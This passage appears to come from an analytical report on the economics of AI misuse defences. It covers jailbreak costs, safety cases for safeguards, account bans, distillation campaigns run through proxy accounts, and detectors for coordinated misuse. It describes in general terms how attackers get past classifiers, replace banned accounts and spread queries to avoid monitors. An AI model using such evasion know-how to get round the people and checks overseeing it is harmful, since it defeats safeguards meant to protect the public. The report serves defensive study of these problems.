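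No attempts on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so the formula would give both an infinite price. Timm and colleagues instead report a statistical lower bound. After 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 random combinations work, and they calculate that finding one at that rate would cost at least $14,200. Even so, up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still work.

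The bound also depends more on the size of the search than on the strength of the safeguard. It is $14,200 for both models in every field, and also for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search found nothing either. It would be the same for a safeguard that would fail within the next thousand combinations and one that would withstand a million.

It also doesn't apply to attackers who search in other ways. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. These attacks cost more to run but can work better against the best-defended models.

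There may be more biological jailbreaks than the results suggest. People who checked the automatic grader's work found that it had missed a third of the successful biological attempts. At that miss rate, a combination that always worked would score 67% and fail the 75% test. The rate must vary between combinations, because ten expert combinations did pass in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3.

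### The weakest model sets the price

An attacker who needs a capable model, and doesn't mind which, will choose the one that is cheapest to break. If the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 rose to $1 million, an attacker who could get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58 would use that instead, which is the same kind of displacement seen with the Mexican car thieves.

Timm and colleagues describe such shopping around as a possibility and haven't observed criminals doing it, but they did it themselves for a harmless purpose. They wrote most of their test requests with a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. They also used downloadable models to rate requests, because commercial ones often refused.

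Downloadable models are the hardest to defend. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any classifiers. The developer also can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.

Attackers displaced to another model do less harm if that model is less capable. In biology, FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so an attacker relying on that method might have to settle for a weaker model. The Institute argues that strong safeguards on the best models can delay misuse and give governments and others time to prepare, even if cheaper models later gain the same abilities.

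Still, how much one company's improvement protects the public depends on its competitors, because attackers can switch to a model that is easier to jailbreak. Strengthening the easiest model affects every attacker who was going to use it, while strengthening the hardest may affect nobody. This is a good argument for a common minimum standard, such as FAR.AI's proposal that none of the jailbreaks in its collection, or easily found variations on them, should work reliably.

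### When computation replaces the expert

Many jailbreak tests ignore effort. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, measures whether a model's safety gets worse when an attack alters a harmful request. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that a test with a fixed number of attempts can give the same score to a model that complies immediately and one that gives in on the tenth attempt. They want to bring back the work factor from older computer security and measure it by the number of arithmetic operations an attack requires.

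Researchers ran three automated attacks on ten small models and recorded how much computing each attack needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The attack that used the most computing needed 20 times as much against a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) as against one with 0.5 billion. The attack that used the least needed only 2.8 times as much and still worked on 94% of requests within ten attempts.

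Most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a bigger model, and only a little from that model's greater resistance to jailbreaks. The bigger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each run takes about 15 times as much computing.

Even the expensive attack cost little. It took three to ten hours on one graphics processor to make up to ten attempts at each of 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. At a rental price of $1 an hour, that is at most five cents per request. These models had no classifiers to protect them, so breaking a well-defended commercial system would cost more.

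Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks expensive could deter attackers as effectively as making attacks fail more often. This can be true when an attack costs a large share of what the attacker stands to gain, but a cost of five cents deters hardly anyone.

Automation can also make an old rating misleading, just as a faster tool weakened Saltzer and Schroeder's four-letter password. Once a program can do a search that used to take an expert 30 hours, that figure no longer measures the effort an attacker needs.

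### One discovery, many users

All these prices are for finding a jailbreak the first time. If the discovery costs $6,000 and 1,000 people use it, the average cost is $6 per person, and someone who reads about it online pays nothing.

Attackers who publish a jailbreak may soon lose the use of it, because developers read the same websites. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, since companies block the ones that circulate widely, so they adapted the underlying ideas instead. Attackers can keep a discovery secret, but then they bear all the time and expense of finding it themselves. Publishing doesn't carry this risk when the target is a downloaded model, because the developer can't repair it.

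A draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 treats the effort of discovery and the effort of reuse separately. It rates jailbreaks that help with hacking from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one before. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of target or task it works on
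- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

A public technique gets the full score on the last point. One that requires months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets zero. If a confidential technique leaks, its zero score may no longer be accurate, and this can happen overnight.

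The first score also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, since every scanner detects the flaw.

Comparing a jailbreak with what attackers can already get makes sense because it measures the extra harm. But when the alternatives include other companies' models, weaker safeguards on those models make a jailbreak of one's own model appear less severe.

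### Testers who don't get banned

Measuring safeguards in hours and dollars also leaves out the attacker's risk of getting caught. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, and those people went on attacking for thousands of hours. In the public demo, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged so that everyone attacked the same system. Anthropic says that with real users it could investigate anyone who repeatedly set off the classifiers and fix the weaknesses they found.

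To estimate how much closing attackers' accounts would help, the number of attempts is more useful than the hours. Testers needed 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk vulnerability in the newest classifiers. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed, an attacker who gave up after the first closure would have about a 0.5% chance of finding the vulnerability before then. An attacker who opened a new account after every closure would need about 200 accounts on average.

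## From hours to risk: a proposed safety case for misuse safeguards

If testers report that getting past a model's safeguards takes 200 hours, the company still can't tell whether the model is safe to release. That much work would deter somebody acting on a whim, but perhaps not somebody who already planned to spend a year on an attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how many attackers the extra hours would stop, and so how much risk remains.

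A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. The argument starts with one broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones that somebody can check. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the broad claim is that an AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected large-scale harm, which a company might count in deaths or dollars a year. Three narrower claims support it:

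- The assistant could add that much harm only by helping novices along one particular route.
- If the safeguards stay on and the company responds to problems as promised, the harm by that route stays below the limit.
- The safeguards do stay on.

A novice here has little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. Nearly all the measurement supports the second claim.

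### Measuring the extra hours

The company's experts first write a set of harmful requests covering the steps an attacker would need help with. Red-teamers then try to get answers from a model with nearly the same safeguards as the product. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards).

For each tester, the company plots an *evasion curve*, which shows the number of requests answered against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. If the curve rises slowly and steadily, each answer took fresh work. If it stays flat for 100 hours and then rises sharply, the tester has probably found a universal jailbreak.

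The measured hours are reliable only if the testers try hard, so Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a bonus for success and drop those who do much worse than the rest. Testers couldn't own shares in the company, since shareholders gain when a product passes its tests. The test is easier than a real attack, because testers can start with the easiest requests and learn at once how good each answer is. It should therefore underestimate the hours a novice needs, which is safer than overestimating them.

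A test can also exaggerate how useful a jailbreak is. In the example, the company updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has spotted, and experts judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day. A novice with a new jailbreak might therefore get only three answers before it stops working, while a tester could get answers to the whole set of test questions in an afternoon. To make the test comparable to real use, the company updates the safeguards during the test every 24 hours or after every three answers, whichever comes first.

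### Counting a ban as lost time

Testers keep their accounts when they are caught, because real bans would make them spend less of the test looking for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. Instead, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, which gives them a reason to avoid detection.

A second red team works out the size of the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite the company's identity checks. Some ways of getting an account are illegal, so experts have to estimate how much time a criminal would save by using them.

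Suppose a tester works for 80 hours and triggers 12 bans, and a new account takes ten hours to get. The tester's score is 80 + 12 × 10 = 200 hours. Adding the time needed to replace banned accounts partly corrects the usual flaw in red-team exercises, where getting caught has no consequences for the tester.

### How many people would persist?

The next step needs a *time-cost curve*, which shows how a novice's chance of success changes with the total time worked. Experts estimate one curve for novices without the assistant. They estimate another for novices with an unguarded assistant, using tests of what the model can do.

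The company then adds the evasion time to the unguarded curve to get the guarded one. If 100 hours of work with an unguarded assistant gives a 30% chance of success, and getting past the safeguards for the same requests takes another 60 hours, then a user of the guarded assistant needs 160 hours to reach 30%.

The last ingredient is the *willingness distribution*, which describes how long people would keep trying. The expected harm per year is then

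R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the average damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after t hours, and f(t) the distribution of hours that people put in. The company calculates R with the guarded assistant, subtracts R without any assistant, and compares the difference with its limit. (The published formula for the case without an assistant contains the curve for the unguarded one. This must be a slip, because safeguards could then never leave any added harm.)

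For example, suppose a novice needs 400 hours to set up a fraud alone, 150 hours with an unguarded assistant, and 350 hours with an assistant whose safeguards add 200 hours. Each year 10,000 people start, and half of those still working give up every 100 hours. For simplicity, assume everyone who puts in the required hours succeeds.

| | Hours needed | People who succeed | Successes added by the assistant |
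|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 400 | 625 | – |
| Unguarded assistant | 150 | 3,536 | 2,911 |
| Guarded assistant | 350 | 884 | 259 |
| Guarded assistant, automated evasion | 152 | 3,487 | 2,862 |

The safeguards prevent 91% of the frauds that the unguarded assistant would have added. If each fraud does $10,000 of damage, the guarded assistant adds about $2.6 million of damage a year, which would pass under a company limit of $5 million.

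In the last row, a program cuts the evasion time from 200 hours to two. The fraudster now needs 152 hours, the safeguards prevent less than 2% of the added frauds, and the damage rises to $28.6 million. The program that Timm and colleagues built to assemble and try jailbreaks suggests that such savings are realistic against weakly defended models. A company using this method should therefore count the hours a person has to spend on the attack, not the hours a computer runs unattended.

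The company can sometimes skip the full calculation. In the example, the unguarded assistant saves a fraudster 250 hours, so if safeguards added 300 hours of work, a sensible fraudster would not use the assistant. Clymer and colleagues recommend the full calculation for less obvious cases.

They also assume that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, to a guarded assistant as to an unguarded one. This could make safeguards look stronger than they are. Suppose some of the requests save the fraudster 150 hours and take 20 hours of evasion, while the rest save 100 hours and take 180. A fraudster who uses the assistant only for the first group and does the rest by hand needs 150 + 20 + 100 = 270 hours instead of 350. That would add 914 frauds a year, three and a half times as many as the table shows.

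### What gets lost when detection becomes time

The estimate in the example depends heavily on how hard it is to replace an account. Bans contribute 120 of the 200 hours. If a new account took one hour instead of ten, the evasion time would fall to 92 hours and the assistant would add 1,244 frauds instead of 259.

Clymer and colleagues' model counts only the time a ban takes up, but their imaginary company also reports the worst offenders to the police. If each of the 12 bans had a 1% chance of leading to prosecution, the fraudster would run an 11% risk of being prosecuted at least once. Somebody willing to give up nine weeks of full-time work might well refuse that risk, and automating the work wouldn't reduce the risk much.

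Leaving out prosecution makes the estimated harm too high, which is acceptable in an argument that the harm is low enough. The omission matters more if the company uses the same model to decide which safeguards to fund, because an identity check that wastes ten hours of an attacker's time would score the same as one that wastes as much time and also gives the police the attacker's name.

The timing of a ban matters too, because the conversion makes the safeguards look better than they are if the ban comes after the last answer. Such a ban adds ten hours to a tester's score, but a real attacker would no longer need the account.

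The defender can also learn from attempts it catches. The daily updates account for part of this, since they block jailbreaks the company has spotted. But the model treats attempts as independent, so catching one attacker doesn't help stop the next, as it can in practice. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic used what it learned from disrupted operations to strengthen its safeguards, and passed intelligence to the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

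Defenders learn less from some kinds of detection. In 2025, Anthropic planned to scan conversations after they had ended, partly to find jailbreaks that its real-time classifiers had missed. By February 2026, when it published its *Risk Report*, Anthropic had given this scanning a lower priority because the results weren't "actionable enough".

### Guesses, novices and short attacks

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The willingness distribution is probably the hardest to estimate, because people planning a mass attack can't be expected to answer surveys honestly. In the fraud example, with the same safeguards and test results, the guarded assistant adds 39 frauds a year if half the fraudsters give up every 50 hours, and 473 if half give up every 200 hours.

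A company can choose cautious values for its guesses, but if it does so for every guess, the model may raise alarms about safe products. Clymer and colleagues compare this to "crying wolf" and leave the problem for later research.

Experiments can replace some of the guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should study people using AI models to measure *harmful capability uplift*, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Anthropic reports one such trial, in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, although every plan still contained critical failures. The trial helps with the time-cost curves, but it covers only two days of planning, and the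 curves have to cover months of practical work.

The proposal also leaves out experts, states and anyone with more than $30,000. A novice within that budget could still buy a jailbreak from somebody more skilled. To prevent this, Clymer and colleagues suggest the company offer rewards for jailbreaks and buy any that go on sale within a novice's budget. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, more than their novice's whole budget. A seller could still sell the same jailbreak to several buyers, though Anthropic points out that one of them might report it to claim the reward.

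The model fixes the number of attempts, so it also leaves out people who try only because an assistant has made the project look easy. The approach works poorly where a few answers are enough to do serious harm, or where there are too many routes to harm for any set of test requests to represent, and both are often true of hacking.

### Testing after release

A model faces many more attackers after its release, and one of them may publish a jailbreak that everyone else can use. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the company to follow three policies:

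1. Release the assistant only if its estimated harm is below the limit.
2. Keep testing after release, and let the red team search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would.
3. If the estimate is heading above the limit, strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month.

They chose a one-month response time arbitrarily, then tested it in a simulation. Novices start attempts at random times, and one day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. The harm doesn't jump immediately, because the attackers still have weeks or months of work to do. With the example's inputs, the harm takes three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response is fast enough.

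Other inputs could easily give a different answer. With the safeguards gone, the fraud in the earlier example takes about 150 hours. Someone working ten hours a week would need 15 weeks, but someone working full time would finish in under four, before the company had to act. People who were already partway through would finish sooner. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers.

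Response times in practice have been mixed. In its February report, Anthropic said it had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks found through its bounty programme and outside testers. It said this had taken longer than it had hoped, but didn't say how long.

A few months later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on July 1, after training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests.

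This shows that a company can withdraw a model quickly and fix a known weakness within a month. But a government ordered the withdrawal, without an estimate like the one Clymer and colleagues propose. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. If those results are right, attackers gained little from the jailbreak, and a company following the three policies might have left Fable 5 available while fixing the weakness.

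### Has any company adopted the method?

No major developer appears to have published a risk estimate based on a model like this one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff helped to write the proposal, presents it as one possible approach in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, and expects developers to adapt it.

Anthropic's public argument about biological weapons comes closest. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that attackers would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only briefly would be of limited use. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". By February 2026, it knew of none that had been available in more than six months.

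This is also an argument about attackers' time, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many people would persist. One day in ten still comes to nine days over a three-month project, and an attacker could save up questions for those days. Anthropic accepts that somebody might get a detailed plan in a single session, though it thinks sustained help is much more useful. It also says that most of the jailbreaks it has found seem to make the model's answers worse.

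Anthropic's February report rated the resulting risk "very low but not negligible". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company later changed this rating to "low" and that such labels have no strict definitions. A numerical limit would at least let outsiders see how far the safeguards could weaken before the company had to act, even if the estimate were rough.

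Other companies' published standards are also qualitative. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the risks of a highly capable model to be "sufficiently minimized" before release. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes safety cases for misuse. One kind is an argument that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Another is an argument that its safeguards are strong enough, and red-teamers look for flaws in those safeguards.

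*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quantifies part of the problem for hacking by dividing an attack's estimated chance of success with AI by its chance without AI. By this measure, the best AI of the time raised the chance of success in all but two of the attack scenarios. But the study assumes that attackers can access the AI, so it provides something like Clymer and colleagues' unguarded curve and doesn't estimate how much safeguards would help.

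Even a complete calculation would depend on the third claim in the safety case, that the safeguards stay on. Clymer and colleagues support it with the company's own commitments and the judgement that outsiders are unlikely to be able to remove the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that safeguards were off for almost a year without an outsider removing them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. The classifiers added no time for these users, regardless of how many hours the classifiers had withstood in tests.

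## Fraudulent accounts and bans: catching misuse spread over many users

*Distillation* means training one AI model on another's answers. Companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes misuse when a rival does it secretly to copy abilities that would take far more time and money to develop. The copier needs thousands or millions of answers, and requesting that many from a single account would soon attract attention. So the copier spreads the requests over many accounts, and the defender has to find those accounts and make losing them a real setback for the copier.

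### The distillation campaigns of 2026

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax collected over 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

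Other American companies described similar campaigns the same month. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attempt to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini models with over 100,000 prompts. Google's systems detected the attempt as it happened. Google traced such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

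The US government then took up the accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an April memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. The memo, which Lawfare quotes, describes "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In September, three security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) issued a joint public warning about distillation by Chinese companies. The warning names six companies and describes systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

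Two days later, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, five of which also appear in the agencies' warning. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the total of the three February campaigns. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Anthropic found the accounts and believed it knew who was behind them, but the ban didn't end the campaign.

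### The price of a ban

The earlier formula for repeated attempts assumed that the first catch ends the attack. An attacker who can replace a banned account for a dollars and carry on will always succeed eventually, and each success costs them on average

(c + da) / (q(1 − d))

The numerator is the average cost of one attempt, which is the effort cost c plus the account's value a times the chance d of losing it. The denominator is the chance that the attempt succeeds unnoticed.

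Suppose again that an attempt costs five cents, the defender notices one attempt in 100, and one unnoticed attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The attacker then makes about 1,010 attempts per success and loses about ten accounts. If a new account costs $20, each success costs about $250, of which $50 is for attempts and $200 is for accounts. The same detector would stop 91% of attackers if the first catch ended the attack, but if they face no sanction beyond losing the account, it only adds about $200 to the cost of each success.

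Now suppose identity checks raise the price of a new account to $2,000, because each account needs a false identity that can pass them. A success then costs the attacker about $20,000.

| Price of a new account (a) | Cost per success when d is 1% | Cost per success when d is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $61 | $167 |
| $20 | $253 | $2,278 |
| $2,000 | $20,253 | $222,278 |

The effects of detection and account price on an attacker's costs multiply. Detecting ten times as many attempts adds about $106 to the cost of a success when an account costs $1, and about $200,000 when it costs $2,000. A better detector is therefore a poor investment for a company that gives free accounts to anyone with an email address. Clymer and colleagues' safety case also converts detection into added effort for the attacker, but measures it in hours instead of dollars.

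When accounts are expensive, nearly all of the attacker's cost comes from replacing them, so automating the attempts saves almost nothing unless a program can also pass the identity check.

In distillation, nearly every answer is useful, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a rare success. The cost of accounts per exchange is therefore more relevant. The table below estimates it for campaigns that Anthropic reported, using the two account prices assumed in the example above. It also assumes that the attacker buys each account once and loses it at the end of the campaign.

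| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day | Account cost per exchange at $20 | At $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 282 | 0.7 cents | $0.71 |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | Not reported | 3 cents | $3 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 | 7.5 cents | $7.50 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 | 36 cents | $36 |

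An attacker who spreads a campaign over more accounts makes each one look more ordinary, but also has to pay for more accounts. Raising the price of an account therefore has the greatest effect on attackers who are hardest to detect by reviewing accounts one at a time.

The companies may have paid much less than these figures. Proxy services share accounts among many customers, and Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Xiaomi also sent requests through some of the accounts Alibaba used. The services also use stolen credit cards and access keys, so other people pay part of the bill, much as the owners of hijacked computers paid for sending spam.

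A company such as Alibaba has more to lose than an anonymous fraudster, so a real sanction is at least conceivable. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that distillation may lead to legal action, but that deters a foreign company only if some court or government can penalise it. Anthropic alone can trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole organisation. The attacker then loses thousands of accounts at once and needs a large reserve of accounts to continue.

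### Why one request or one account isn't enough

The other way to make bans a bigger obstacle to attackers is to detect more of the misuse. Anthropic's example of a typical distillation prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any office worker might send that, but it becomes suspicious when variations on it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A filter that checks one request at a time can't detect this pattern. A limit on each account's use doesn't help much either, because six requests a day is fewer than many ordinary customers send.

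Other kinds of misuse can also look harmless when each request is viewed separately. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, and neither question would justify a refusal.

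The alternative is *account-level monitoring*, which looks for patterns of misuse across many requests or accounts. It also suits attacks that need many tries. In 2026, researchers published an automated attack that needed so many queries that they recommended account-level monitoring as a defence.

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how much a provider gains by following one user over time. They needed questions that a safe model refuses and a weak one can't answer, because an attacker has no reason to trick a strong model into giving help that is available elsewhere. From 4,800 machine-written candidates, they kept 50 in biology and some in cybersecurity. They then tested whether detectors could distinguish requests made by splitting up these harmful questions from requests made by splitting up permitted questions on similar subjects.

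Each detector's score is its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An off-the-shelf detector that read one request at a time scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the split-up questions. After training on samples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 on the jailbreaks and 0.76 on the split-up questions.

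The defence that tracks each user keeps the 30 most suspicious requests from that user's history and shows them together to a model, which judges whether the user is harmful. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model and from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one. Keeping the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones preserves old warning signs. The method only needs to store a few requests and run the model one extra time. But attackers who adapted to it could still cause considerably more false alarms.

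The method assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to that user, which proxy services make difficult. Anthropic investigated an account used to write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. It found that the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. A monitor that treated the account as one user would have mixed one customer's virology work with the other customers' requests.

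### When attackers are rare

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if very few users are attackers. Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct.

This is the *base-rate problem*. Stefan Axelsson showed in 1999 how badly it affects programs that look for break-ins on computer networks, where nearly all activity is innocent. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that the program flags 1% of innocent activity, so an alarm can be far less than 99% likely to be right.

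If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, finding the 90 attackers takes about 1,700 hours, or almost 19 hours per attacker. Catching all 100 attackers instead of 90 would hardly improve the odds that an alarm is correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one honest account in 11,000.

Brown and colleagues' best result was an AUC of 0.86, which means that an honest user outscores an attacker 14% of the time. Among a million users, the average attacker would rank below about 140,000 honest ones. Attackers should be easier to pick out in real traffic, because the honest users in the benchmark all asked about sensitive subjects, while most real customers want help with emails or code.

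A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent, both checks flag 81 attackers and 100 honest users, so 45% of the users flagged twice are attackers. Two programs that read the same conversations are likely to make the same mistakes, so comparing payment details or network addresses should work better as a second check.

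The problem is also smaller for bulk misuse. If 24,000 of the million accounts were fraudulent, 69% of the first detector's alarms would be correct. A distillation campaign needs many accounts, which makes fraudulent accounts less rare, but somebody planning a poisoning may need only one.

### Accounts that act together

A provider can look for groups of accounts whose requests are unusual in the same way, instead of judging accounts one at a time. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how well this works when payments, devices and network addresses no longer connect the accounts, leaving only the requests as evidence.

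The data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each internet address as an account and developed the detectors on about a million messages from 98,000 addresses, sent over 56 weeks. Khilar then ran the final versions once on data from 17 later weeks not used in the design. For each test, 50 simulated colluding accounts replaced ordinary ones. Together they sent about 1,640 questions a week, and none sent more than a typical user.

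The detectors summarise the topics of each account's requests, compare them with the previous month's traffic, and pick out the group of accounts that differs from it most consistently. They raise an alarm if this group stands out more than the groups picked out in past weeks without a campaign.

They caught simple campaigns, which worked through a ready-made set of maths questions, in 86% to 100% of the later weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Detectors that judged each account separately had caught such campaigns in at most 1% of the earlier weeks.

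Defenders need to compare groups with past groups because honest users also act together. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework the night before it is due, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. Defenders can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week. If some honest groups behave exactly as a campaign would, no test of the requests alone can catch the campaign without flagging those groups too.

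In the tests, the three main detectors raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of weeks when ten accounts worked through a standard set of maths problems, as an honest team might do to evaluate a model. An alarm therefore shows that a group of accounts has moved to a new subject together, but not that anyone is copying the model.

The bigger limitation is scale. Colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the main tests, but 50 colluders among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. When colluders were 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that reliably caught campaigns while keeping false alarms low. Part of the difficulty was finding the right accounts among so many. In one set of tests, the colluders as a group would still have scored high enough to raise an alarm, but the detector picked out other accounts.

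The method probably works best once a provider has found part of a campaign through other evidence. Given 30% of the colluding accounts, it identified 96% to 100% of them, although Khilar set the thresholds with hindsight and assumed the campaign's size was known. A provider could find the first accounts through shared payment methods or synchronised timing, the kind of evidence that revealed DeepSeek's accounts in Anthropic's February report.

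### Stealth as a cost

Khilar also trained a small model on the questions and answers from each campaign to measure how much benefit an attacker loses by hiding. After 3,000 questions, a simple campaign improved the model's score on school maths problems by 10.4 percentage points. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved it by at most 4.4 points, or 42% as much. A simple campaign gained 7.5 points from 1,000 questions, so hiding more than tripled the number of questions needed for the same benefit. The threat of detection therefore increased the effort required even of attackers who were never caught, as Ehrlich's account of crime predicts.

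The threat of detection depends on the penalty that follows an alarm. The simple campaign typically set off its first alarm within a week, but by then the attacker's model had gained 8.8 points. The best hidden campaign gained half as much from nearly twice as many questions. If the only penalty is losing 50 accounts at $20 each, an attacker might sensibly ignore the detectors and pay $1,000 for a new set every week. At $2,000 an account, a new set costs $100,000 and hiding looks more attractive.

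The 42% figure is uncertain because it comes from one very small model, one maths test and two training runs, and the hidden campaigns gained between 4 and 18 problems out of 400. Hiding also caused no loss when the copier's model already had the skill and only had to learn how to present its answers. The companies that Anthropic accuses already have capable models, so they may lose less by hiding than Khilar's small model did.

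### Milder responses than a ban

A provider that can't trust its alarms needs a less drastic response than an automatic ban. Khilar recommends human review and proposes a further test for groups that look suspicious. The provider slows the group's service in randomly chosen weeks and watches whether the work moves to other accounts. As with the airport's random checkpoints, the attacker can't predict which weeks will be chosen. In simulations, the test took twelve weeks and caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged an honest team with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

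The provider can also make its answers less useful to a copier, which lowers the attacker's gain rather than raising their effort or risk. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, and Google says its defences can make the copied model worse. Customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers too, perhaps without ever finding out why. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that change individual answers stop working if the copier trains the copied model further, and suggests defences that consider requests in batches.

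An identity check is easier to justify on weak evidence than a ban, because an honest user can pass it and carry on. Anthropic can require one when it sees signs that somebody is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In February, it announced stricter verification for student accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that attackers most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

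Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest users. In the example with a million accounts, suppose a check takes five minutes and one honest user in 100 would leave rather than show a passport.

| | Check everyone | Check only flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts checked | 100 | 90 |
| Time honest users lose | 83,000 hours | 830 hours |
| Honest users who leave | 10,000 | 100 |

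An identity check can shut some legitimate users out rather than just take five minutes of their time. A dissident may need anonymity, and some people have no document that the system accepts. The provider also ends up with a collection of identity documents worth stealing.

### Trusted access

For the most dangerous subjects, a provider can run a *trusted-access programme*, which vets users in advance and gives those who pass abilities that the provider withholds from everyone else.

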